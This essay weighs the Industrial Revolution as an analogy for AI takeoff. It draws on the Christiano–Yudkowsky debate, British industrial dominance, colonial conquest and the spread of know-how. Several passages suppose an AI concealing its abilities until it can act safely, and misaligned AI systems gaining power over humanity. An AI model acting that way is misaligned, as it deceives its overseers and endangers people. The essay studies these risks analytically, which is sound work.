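# The Industrial Revolution as an analogy for an AI transition with no decisive actor

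## The argument and where it comes from

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand production to machine production. It began in Britain in about 1760, with cotton-spinning machines, coal and the steam engine, and reached much of Europe and North America over the next century. Electrification followed from about 1880, when the first public power stations opened, but factories and homes took decades to switch to electric motors and lighting. Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies because most sectors use them and they keep improving long after their invention. Their diffusion, or spread from the first users to others, involved thousands of firms and many governments.

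Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many companies and states at once, with no moment at which one party could take control. Others expect the first project that builds sufficiently capable AI to leave everyone else behind. Which view is right affects how people should prepare. If one project will dominate, its technical choices and intentions decide almost everything, and it has to get them right the first time. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the usual mixture of competition, law and diplomacy.

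Robin Hanson, an economist, made the industrial comparison in 2008, in a blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson thought AI would arrive as industry had, through many people improving many things over decades. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and the world ended up different although nobody can name the day it industrialized. Yudkowsky expected the whole transition to take between a few hours and a few years. He thought that once researchers had roughly human-like AI, more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and the AI's own contributions to research would carry it far past human ability. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less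 likely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the defence of the gradual view, which he set out in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds".

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. A company that could take over the world but chooses not to still has this advantage. A decisive actor is a single state, company, group or AI system that holds a decisive strategic advantage at some point.

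"Takeoff" means the transition to very powerful AI. In a fast takeoff, one project jumps far ahead before weaker AI has transformed the world. In a soft takeoff, also called slow or continuous, progress has no such jump and many projects share in it. A soft takeoff could still be quick. Christiano's slogan, as Kokotajlo (2019) heard it from him, was that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took the 80 years from 1760 to 1840, the AI transition would take between about ten months and eight years.

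### The premises

The most complete short statement of the argument comes from somebody who wrote it down in order to oppose it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, paraphrased what he had been hearing from others at the start of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In numbered form it goes roughly like this:

1. Progress in AI is continuous. Sudden jumps in what a technology can do are very rare.
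2. No single project will produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined.
3. Know-how spreads from project to project, through trade and through theft.
4. Rivals therefore stay only slightly less powerful than the leader, and they can form coalitions against it.
5. So no project and no AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody gets a moment in which to seize control.

The first premise, continuity, does not establish the conclusion on its own, though people often defend that premise and then treat the conclusion as settled. Continuity is about how the best available AI improves over time, while the conclusion is about who owns it. A monopolist could improve its AI smoothly and still have no rivals. The conclusion therefore depends on the premises about rivals, copying and coalitions, which rest on facts about trade, secrecy and politics that graphs of AI progress don't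 show. The coalition premise is demanding because the rivals have to notice that the leader is becoming dangerous, agree about it, and act while acting together still works.

"Only slightly less powerful" is also ambiguous, because a lead can be measured in clock time, as how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, or in ideas, as the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. When progress speeds up, the same number of months contains more discoveries. Kokotajlo used this to argue that even if Christiano's slogan is true, there is at least a 30 percent chance that one project gets a decisive strategic advantage. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew one of his main arguments as flawed and offered an improved version.

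The conclusion also limits the remedies available to people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. A pivotal act is one deliberate action by one actor that ends the period of acute AI risk. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that humanity should look instead for a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions reach the same result through many separate acts. He grants that this requires more coordination, but thinks it may still be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has an older entry, *Pivotal act*, that defines the term more broadly as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, however many people take part.

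If the industrial argument is right, nobody will have enough of a lead to carry out most pivotal acts in the narrower sense, though some might need less of a lead than dominating the world does. Some people reach the same view more directly, by pointing out that history contains no pivotal act so far. A participant in the online discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* calls this a very weak argument, because artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can) would be new in world history, and the modest effects of earlier events don't limit what it could do. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for ruling out a decisive actor and doesn't give a reason to expect one.

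### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Proponents of the argument usually cite Christiano. His "Takeoff Speeds" defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, and likewise over eight years before two. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because any year in which a growing economy doubles is part of a four-year interval in which it also at least doubles.

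World output doubled about every 25 years at the time of Alexander's essay, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling means about 19 percent a year and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. Christiano expects the economy to pass through the intermediate stage because he sees AI as one more step in a very long run of superexponential growth, growth whose percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola,

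Y = C / (T − t),

where Y is output, t is the date, C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity (a real economy would leave the curve before then). Output doubles whenever the remaining time, T − t, halves. With eight years remaining, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that takes two, and the next takes one. On this curve only two years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling. Christiano's test does not depend on this exact formula, but the example shows how little comfort the word "slow" offers. Governments would have a few years of obvious upheaval in which to react.

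Whether the Industrial Revolution was continuous depends on the time scale, so both sides of the debate over AI progress can cite it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic trend, so one can call the whole history continuous, but that on a scale of millennia industry seems to come out of nowhere. It settles on "continuous, but fast". Alexander's plot of British output shows no visible break, only a smooth exponential curve. The argument about a decisive actor depends on whether change is gradual compared with the time rivals need to copy, buy or ally.

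Christiano's main reason is that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He adds an argument from incentives. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, before any system gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a cheaper and earlier system should give someone else a large one, which they could use against the latecomer.

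Continuity matters for power because a decisive advantage is an advantage over particular rivals. Christiano thought that even a rather crude AGI would almost certainly have been decisive in the world of 2018, but that it would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already made rich, well armed and strange. The incentive argument assumes that several parties can raise the money and that investors can foresee the profits. If only one or two companies can afford the attempt, the same company may well own both the earlier, weaker system and the later, stronger one.

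The historical record gives Christiano some support. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, measures a jump in a technology by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a machine gains 5 units of speed a year and a new design adds 50 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The group reports in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument it has seen persuades it that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are extremely rare, but it considers the question open. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which is awkward for this topic because their significance was military.

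The argument does not rule out a decisive actor. Christiano allowed that a 12-month lead might be decisive at such a fast pace, but he thought it would be about as hard to get as having aeroplanes 30 years early. The comparison fits his slogan, since 30 years of progress at the old pace takes one year at a pace 30 times faster. It assumes that staying a year ahead gets harder in proportion as the field speeds up, which is plausible if rivals speed up too but doubtful if the leader's own AI causes most of the acceleration. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, even though he is the best-known defender of the opposite view.

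### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question in 2021, first in written comments and then in a chat. Yudkowsky does not dispute that every invention has precursors, but he argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers' predecessors did not fly at all. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency was using nearly all of its ideas and handling a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of human intelligence but have built nothing resembling a tenth of a space programme.

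Christiano concedes that chimpanzees and humans are the best case against him. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could release a large unused ability. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap once somebody remembers, but only because management had neglected something obvious. AI companies want useful systems, so they will not neglect such gains. Yudkowsky replies that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting ability was general enough to build reactors. If a modest change to a brain can open up so many fields at once, a modest change to an AI might too, and developers' wish for steady returns does not prevent it.

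The disagreement is sharpest over AI that improves AI. Christiano holds that AI which is mediocre at this will come before AI which is great at it, so research will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky answers that a small change can have a very large effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom sets off on average 0.999 others, the reaction dies away; at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. He can accept that mediocre self-improvement comes first, but only by a month or an hour. Alexander finds the comparison hard to apply, because an AI's improvements do not decay as a dwindling reaction does, and any system that can keep improving itself is already above the threshold in some sense. He also thinks Yudkowsky's argument requires gaps in progress, where AI helps research a little, then stops helping for a long stretch, then suddenly does everything, and he sees no particular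 evidence for them. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that a jump is likely. However, progress could still accelerate smoothly but very steeply inside one company, and that could produce a decisive actor without any gap.

Yudkowsky's remaining objections concern what outsiders would see. Regulators approve new products slowly, so useful AI might exist for years without showing up in world output; he has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. A sufficiently capable AI with aims of its own might also hide its abilities until it could act on them safely. In either case, Christiano's test could fail even though the underlying technology had improved smoothly. These objections weaken the argument about power more than the forecast about growth, because coalitions form against threats their members can see. If the leader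 keeps its AI in-house, or the AI conceals its abilities, rivals may not learn that they need to combine until it is too late.

Alexander judges the debate by how forecasters responded to it. When he wrote in 2022, the probability of a slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, was 69 percent on the forecasting site Metaculus, about 4 percent lower than before the debate. Forecasters still favoured Christiano but had moved slightly towards Yudkowsky. Alexander advises preparing for either scenario. He also complains that both men keep returning to analogies, with Christiano favouring industry, ships and chess programs and Yudkowsky favouring bombs, aeroplanes and apes. Since people can reach any answer they like by choosing the comparison, an argument from the Industrial Revolution needs to show that the causes that kept power dispersed then are still at work.

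In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more recent version of the claim that there will be no single moment. They argue that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-run transformation of the economy is uncertain. Several commentators had by then called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, and Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that the label is not very informative. They reject the analogy with nuclear weapons because they think it leads to wrong predictions and bad policy. Their forecast is very different from Christiano's, in which output at some point doubles in a year. They rely on slow adoption, while he expects adoption to speed up along with everything else, so a reader who accepts his reasons should not be reassured by their argument.

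### Control and influence

People also use the industrial comparison to argue that nobody at the start of such a transition can do much about how it turns out. Ben Garfinkel made this case in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, which asked whether people who care about the far future should work on AI. He objected to the common inference that because AI will change the world enormously, working on it is a good way to shape the future. Electricity, steel, the wheel and the steam engine also changed the world enormously, yet an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for the people of today had no obvious way to bring that about.

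The Englishman lacked what Garfinkel calls leverage. To have it, a person must find something that is not yet settled, that will last for a very long time once it is, and whose long-run effects he can judge in advance to be good or bad. Garfinkel doubts that history offers many such cases. The design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War seem to have had lasting effects, and some choices in the major religions have held for thousands of years. But he finds few examples that have lasted even for centuries, and fewer still where the people involved could have known what to wish for. He thought it unlikely that anyone would make a truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even with rapid progress. He did not conclude that people should leave the field, because AI safety and governance at least had plausible routes to a lasting effect, which put them ahead of most alternatives,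 and very few people were working on them.

Garfinkel's claim is logically independent of the claim that nobody could seize control, so evidence that power will stay dispersed is not evidence that early choices will have no lasting effect. The men who drafted the US Constitution had nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage, yet their decisions still constrain American governments. Conversely, a conqueror can hold overwhelming power and leave behind little that he intended. Britain became the leading industrial and imperial power, but we can't infer from that alone whether an Englishman in 1780 could have foreseen or directed what it would do with its position. Alexander's description of a gradual takeoff is close to both ideas, with many opportunities to affect things and no central point from which to do it, but he makes an exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps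 the largest companies. Garfinkel's example is a private person, so we can learn less from it about what a parliament could have done.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI capable of speeding up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that people would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include autocracies that AI helps to sustain, races to claim resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Society cannot leave all of these to wiser people or better AI later, because some can only be influenced early. This is a reason to think that today's position differs from that of 1780. The British had generations to notice what factories were doing to their workers and to pass laws about it, while a transition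 lasting a few years gives fewer chances to correct a first mistake.

This reply explains why a decision about resources in space might last, but it is still hard to know which decision would look good a thousand years on, which was half of Garfinkel's difficulty. The reply does not require a decisive actor, because a dozen states could permanently divide those resources without any one of them being able to dominate the rest.

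## How much power the first industrial countries gained

The argument that AI will have no decisive actor depends on the Industrial Revolution having had none. Britain is the obvious candidate for a decisive actor, because it industrialized first and for much of the nineteenth century made more manufactured goods than any other Western country. Economic historians measure its lead by its share of either world manufacturing or total world output.

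Paul Bairoch published the standard estimates for manufacturing in 1982. He counted handicrafts as well as factory goods, which is why China and India start with such large shares. In the table, his percentages up to 1900 come from a Macmillan textbook page, *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Those for 1913 come from two papers by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, *Industrialization* (2014) and *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (2020).

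| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing output grew twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, then fell by two fifths by 1913. Angus Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated gross domestic product (GDP), which also includes farming and services. He has no figure for 1750, but his estimates for earlier and later years show a much lower peak in Britain's share.

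| Share of world GDP (%) | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 |
| Germany | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 |

The two measures differ so much because most people in the nineteenth century farmed, so a country with many people had a large GDP even without factories. In 1820 China had 37 percent of the world's population and 33 percent of its GDP, while Britain had 2 percent of the population and 5 percent of the GDP.

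Bairoch and Maddison also disagreed about Asia. Bairoch thought that China in 1800 was about as rich per head as Western Europe. Maddison thought that Western Europe was twice as rich as China by 1820, and he complained that Bairoch's notes on Asia were thin and often cited his own unpublished estimates. Maddison was criticizing Bairoch's figures for national income, but the early manufacturing figures for China and India deserve similar caution. If Maddison is right, some of the gap between Europe and Asia opened before the steam engine. Crafts agrees, and reports that British output per head in 1750 was more than twice China's.

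Britain's share of the newest industries was far larger than either table suggests. In 1850 it had something close to a monopoly in the leading technology, cotton spinning. The county of Lancashire alone had about 46 percent of the world's cotton spindles, according to Crafts, which implies around 70 percent for the whole country. Britain also had 43 percent of world exports of manufactured goods in both 1850 and 1875.

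### How the United States and Germany caught up

The United States passed Britain in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and Germany did so between 1900 and 1913. By Maddison's figures, the whole American economy was already almost as large as Britain's in 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913.

*The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022), a magazine essay in Works in Progress, says the United States overtook Britain in output per person in the 1890s, but Maddison's estimates put Britain still about 10 percent ahead in 1900. Germany did not catch up before the First World War. Crafts reports that its GDP per head rose from 56 percent of the British level in 1871 to 74 percent in 1913. Germany could still pass Britain in total output because it had 65 million people to Britain's 46 million. The United States had 98 million. Once larger countries could use roughly the same techniques,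 Britain's smaller population mattered more than its early start.

Crafts attributes most of Germany's faster growth to catching up. Germans were still leaving low-productivity farms for industry, a shift Britain had largely completed, and this added about 0.36 percentage points a year to German productivity growth, compared with 0.06 in Britain. Germany also invested 12.8 percent of its GDP at home, while Britain invested 8 percent at home and sent about a third of its savings abroad. Germany had drawn ahead in chemicals and electrical goods, and Crafts connects this with its universities, which had 25,000 science and technology students in 1910, compared with 3,000 in Britain.

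The American advantage was harder to copy. The United States had cheap fuel and raw materials, a huge domestic market and a shortage of skilled labour, so American firms developed methods that used a lot of material and machinery but few skilled workers. Those methods were not profitable in Britain. Lancashire's mill owners long seemed backward for keeping the mule, an older spinning machine, when 90 percent of American spindles were of the newer ring type. But later research, recounted in Works in Progress, found that skilled mule spinners were cheap enough in Lancashire to make the mule the sensible choice.

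Many people at the time blamed Britain's decline on complacent businessmen, bankers who preferred foreign railways, or poor schools. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1970 that Britain was growing about as fast as its resources and the available technology allowed. Crafts accepts much of her defence, including the point about foreign investment, but thinks British governments spent too little on research and technical education. The disagreement matters for the analogy because if Britain fell behind through avoidable mistakes, we can learn less from its decline about what a better-run leader could have done. On present evidence, better policy would have slowed the decline but not prevented it.

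Britain's decline was also relative. McCloskey calculated that German industrialization cost Britain at most 0.2 percent of its national income in 1913. That gave British consumers little reason for concern, but the navy had more, because military strength depends on what rivals can build.

Cotton is an exception. Lancashire still had 46 percent of the world's spindles in 1903, although by then everybody knew the technology and Lancashire wages were six times the Japanese level. Its dense network of suppliers, skilled workers and merchants was hard to reproduce elsewhere. Jeffrey Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, disputes the standard account that countries rise by dominating new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Cotton after 1870 is some evidence against that account, because Britain kept its hold on the industry while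 losing its place as the largest industrial economy.

### Why Britain could not dominate its peers

Britain's economy grew slowly by later standards, which helped limit the power it gained from industrializing first. Crafts estimates growth at 1.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, 1.7 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 2.3 percent from 1830 to 1860. Much of this was population growth, and output per person grew by less than half a percent a year until 1830. At 2.3 percent growth, a country of the same size that was ten years behind Britain would have had an economy about a fifth smaller. A somewhat larger population, or a government willing to tax more heavily to fund its army, could make up that gap.

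McCloskey thinks these growth rates are too low. In *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (2009), she argues that they imply almost no productivity growth in glass, shoemaking, chemicals and many other trades, although studies of individual industries found plenty. She would also date the acceleration decades earlier. But she calls this a difference of emphasis, and both sides agree that something unprecedented happened in Britain around 1820, give or take forty years. Even by her account, British income per head took most of a century to double.

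In 1820, by Maddison's estimates, the economies of Britain, France and the territory that later became the Soviet Union were within about 6 percent of each other in size. Britain was richer per person, but France had about one and a half times as many people and the Russian lands more than twice as many. Britain had defeated Napoleon only in a coalition with Russia, Austria and Prussia. The settlement of 1815 left several great powers in place, and the victors promised to act together if France again threatened to dominate Europe. British governments mostly tried to preserve this balance of power, in which states combine against any one that seems likely to dominate the others. They lacked the army to replace it with British rule and had little wish to pay for one.

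The Crimean War of 1853–56 shows the limits of industrial superiority against a large European state. In 1860, Britain stood at 64 and Russia at 8 on Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, as reproduced in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Britain fought alongside France, which had the larger army, and with Ottoman and later Sardinian troops, yet the allies needed almost a year to take one naval base, Sevastopol. Russia accepted limits on its forces in the Black Sea but repudiated them in 1870. Britain's navy could blockade ports, protect trade and land troops on a coast, but it could not take and hold the interior of Russia.

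The other powers seldom tried to combine against Britain, even though it had the largest navy and the most advanced industry. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that states often form coalitions against a dominant land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval and commercial power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with it became more common. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. According to the University of Oxford's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, Blagden replied that geography matters as much, since many of the differences arise because leading sea powers have usually been islands or nearly so.

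On either explanation, Britain's neighbours tolerated its lead partly because it could not easily conquer them. This casts doubt on the premise that rivals will form a coalition against an AI leader. A company or state that sold useful AI services and claimed nobody's territory might resemble Victorian Britain more than Napoleon, and other governments might prefer to be its customers. But they would be safe only if its power to coerce them stayed as limited as Britain's.

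### What industrial countries did to everyone else

The same British lead had very different results outside the great powers. After Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium in 1839, Britain sent a fleet. It included the *Nemesis*, an East India Company iron steamer that could carry heavy guns into shallow rivers and move against wind and current. In January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped destroy a squadron of Chinese war junks near Canton. The next year steamers towed British sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government made peace within weeks, gave up Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade.

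Britain defeated China even though China's economy in 1820 had been about six times the size of Britain's, so a country's share of world output is a poor guide to whether it can defeat another. Russia's economy was much smaller than China's, but Russia was far harder for Britain to coerce because it had a large modern army and a heartland that ships couldn't reach. Britain failed to dominate its peers because they had similar weapons and could fight it on land. People who cite its peak share of 23 percent of world manufacturing, or 9 percent of world GDP, as proof that it had no decisive advantage are giving the wrong reason.

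Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) is the best-known account of how industry made conquest possible. Historians had long debated why Europeans wanted colonies, and Headrick added that Europeans also needed the means, which new technology supplied by making colonies much cheaper to acquire. River steamers and quinine, which protects against malaria, let Europeans travel inland in places where disease had killed most of their predecessors. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat large armies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 11,000 opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. Steamship lines, the Suez Canal, telegraph cables and railways made it affordable to govern and exploit the conquered territory.

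Milestone Documents' *Origins and Modes*, a teaching text, puts European control at about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and about 85 percent on the eve of the First World War. Macmillan's *How did Western imperialism change after 1880?* puts it at almost 84 percent by the early 1900s, with a quarter of the world's territory under Britain alone. These percentages exaggerate how much land European governments ruled. The 84 percent includes former colonies in the Americas, as daviddarling.info's *imperialism in the 19th century* notes, so it counts the United States and Brazil as places of European influence. European control also shrank in some places after 1800. Between 1804 and 1824, France lost Haiti, Portugal lost Brazil and Spain lost most of the rest of Latin America, according to a McGraw Hill textbook.

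The figures also combine different kinds of rule. In *The World and the West*, Philip Curtin objects that histories of European empire group unlike experiences together as colonialism. He separates true empires, in which a few foreigners governed a large native population, from "plural societies" such as South Africa and Algeria, where settlers made up more than about 5 percent of the people. China fits neither type because it lost wars and ports but kept its own government.

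Industry cannot explain all of Europe's colonial expansion. Europeans already controlled a third of the world's land before there were steamships, and the East India Company had conquered much of India by 1818 with sailing ships, muskets and mostly Indian soldiers. Some colonial powers were also not very industrial. Portugal kept large African territories, and Russia scored 15 on Bairoch's industrialization index in 1900, when Britain scored 100. A country could take part in the conquests if it could buy or make enough modern weapons. Industry increased an advantage that European states already had and let them extend it to central Africa and inland China, where they had previously made little progress.

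The conquering states did not need to act as a bloc. Each wanted territory partly to keep it from the others, and this competition sped up the division of Africa after 1880. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that navies let political leaders intervene in distant places where their interests are marginal, which fits the Victorian record well. Although Britain could not use its fleet to govern France, it could intervene in many places where its interests justified only a small war.

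The conquered and threatened states outnumbered the Europeans but never formed a general coalition against them. These states were far apart, many were at war with each other, and some rulers found a European ally useful against a neighbour. A few avoided conquest by acquiring modern weapons or the industry to make them. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 with imported rifles and artillery. Japan built a modern army, navy and industrial base after 1868 and soon had colonies of its own.

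### Two readings of the record

A small group of industrial states gained an overwhelming advantage over almost everyone outside the group, but no single state gained a decisive strategic advantage over the world, because none could have subdued the other industrial powers.

A critic of the industrial analogy can argue that competition among powerful actors protects only those actors. This would remove the reassurance people draw from the analogy, that competition among many AI projects will keep anyone from being dominated. Competition among the industrial powers protected Belgium and France from Britain. It did not protect the Congo, which the king of the Belgians took as his personal property in 1885, and the rivals' haste probably made matters worse for Africans generally. If the analogy holds, a dozen companies or three governments with advanced AI would have trouble dominating each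 other, but those without it could still lose most of their independence. If the powerful group consists of AI systems whose aims differ from ours, all of humanity could be in the position of the colonized, even if no single system was ever in charge.

A defender of the analogy can reply that the claim was about single actors, and that the record supports it. Britain had the largest lead any country has had in a general-purpose technology and remained the largest Western manufacturer for decades, but it could never have imposed its will on Russia, France, Germany and the United States together. The industrial countries as a group were jealous rivals who could not carry out a single plan, and they fought each other from 1914 to 1918. The group was also open to newcomers, including the United States, a former colony, and Japan, which joined within two generations. McCloskey calls Europe's lead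 an episode, which ended as other countries borrowed its techniques, much as Europeans had once borrowed theirs.

The defender is right about the narrow claim, which matters to anyone planning a pivotal act based on a modest lead. But most people who use the analogy want it to show more than that, and on the broader claim the critic has the stronger argument. The episode did end, but that is limited consolation, since about a century passed between China's first defeat and the end of the foreign privileges that followed from it. Recovery also depended on the defeated peoples surviving and being able to learn from the victors. Those conditions might not hold if the stronger party were an AI with no use for humans.

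### How much one case can prove

The Industrial Revolution happened once. A rough way to see how little this settles is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose we begin with no idea how often a transition of this size produces a decisive actor, and treat every frequency between never and always as equally likely. If n such transitions have happened and s of them produced one, the probability that the next will is

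(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no cases, the rule gives one half. Including the Industrial Revolution (n = 1, s = 0) lowers this to one third. Counting electrification and computing as separate cases lowers it to one fifth, but they are not really independent evidence because they happened in a world of states that industry had already shaped. The rule also treats all the cases as alike, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

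The Industrial Revolution is a single case, and a good deal of luck shaped how it went. Crafts finds it fairly easy to explain why Britain was well placed to industrialize early, but much harder to explain why the decisive inventions came when they did. He suggests that the chance of a key advance was small in any one year but built up over a long period, so nobody could have predicted the date, or perhaps even the country. The spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning several threads at once, would have been profitable at the wages English workers were already earning in 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it.

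A country other than Britain might have industrialized first. Britain had about 2 percent of the world's people, a small army and a sea between itself and its rivals. We do not know what would have happened if a continental state with American resources and several times Britain's population had industrialized fifty years before its rivals. This matters for AI because the leading countries, the United States and China, are both far larger than Georgian Britain was. Some writers use Britain's rise to project how large a share of world output the United States might reach.

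Britain's history is only one case, but it is enough to disprove the claim that the leader in a general-purpose technology must end up ruling the world. The colonial record likewise disproves the claim that nobody is in danger as long as several powers share the lead. To estimate a probability for AI from the same history, we would need to know which limits on British power have a counterpart today. Some plainly do not. For example, British power stopped where ships could not go, but an AI system can operate wherever there are computers and a network connection.

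## How know-how escaped its owners

Britain's lead shrank partly because other countries learned its methods. They bought British machines, hired British workers and sent people to look round British factories, although Parliament tried for more than a century to stop them.

### The British bans

A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled craftsmen for work abroad. A craftsman who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. At the time, the government worried mainly about ironfounders and watchmakers. As the textile trades became more valuable, Parliament banned the export of their tools, starting with wool and silk in 1750 and adding cotton and linen in 1774. In 1781 it extended the ban to textile machines and to models and drawings of them.

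Foreign governments worked to get around these laws. Weightman, in *The Industrial Revolutionaries*, describes spies from Russia, Denmark, Sweden, Prussia and above all France, some posing as learned tourists and others as workmen. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he collected samples, tools and details of English methods, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

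Samuel Slater got round the bans without carrying a machine or a drawing. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, who had built the first successful water-powered cotton mill. Slater sailed for New York in 1789, aged 21. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines of Arkwright's type, but nobody there could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 he had a water-powered mill spinning cotton at Pawtucket.

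Brown's difficulty was common. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, reports that foreigners who bought British machinery or obtained the designs often made little progress until they brought in experienced engineers and workers. The ban on recruiting people was therefore at least as important as the ban on exporting machines. It was also harder to enforce, because an emigrant could lie about his trade.

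William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, took similar knowledge to the Continent. He tried Russia and Sweden first, then in 1799 began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John opened an engineering works at Seraing, near Liège, with money from the Dutch king, who then ruled the area. The works grew to include coal mines, blast furnaces and engine shops, and it sold machines and later locomotives to much of Europe. John reportedly boasted that new inventions reached Seraing within ten days of appearing in England. Other countries could now buy modern machinery from a supplier not subject to British law.

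Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, used the records of the Board of Trade, the department that coordinated the bans. He credits the officials with great ingenuity but concludes that the policy became increasingly self-contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament repealed the restrictions on craftsmen in 1824 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843. For those nineteen years, a mechanic could legally emigrate knowing the design of a machine he could not legally export. The Board also licensed the export of many machine tools, which foreigners could use to make the machines they were not allowed to buy.

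British industrialists disagreed about the export bans. Spinners and weavers wanted to keep their machines from foreign competitors, but the people who built the machines wanted to sell them abroad. Grace's Guide reports that many manufacturers also thought the bans encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery.

The bans may still have delayed Britain's competitors. Arkwright's mill opened in 1771, nineteen years before Slater's, but the War of Independence and a shortage of mechanics would have delayed an American mill anyway.

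### Boulton and Watt's monopoly

The Scottish engineer James Watt used a patent to protect his invention. The steam engines of his youth, designed by Thomas Newcomen, condensed steam inside the cylinder. This cooled the metal on each stroke, so the next stroke wasted coal reheating it. Watt's engine drew the steam off into a separate condenser, which kept the cylinder hot and cut coal use by more than half. He patented the idea in 1769. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent until 1800, and Watt became partners with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer.

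For the next 25 years these two men had the sole right in Britain to the most efficient engine in the world. They usually charged a customer one third of the value of the coal their engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine. Both became rich. They sued engineers who built similar condensers, and won the important cases in the 1790s. Historians still argue whether the patent delayed the high-pressure engines that Richard Trevithick and others built soon after it expired.

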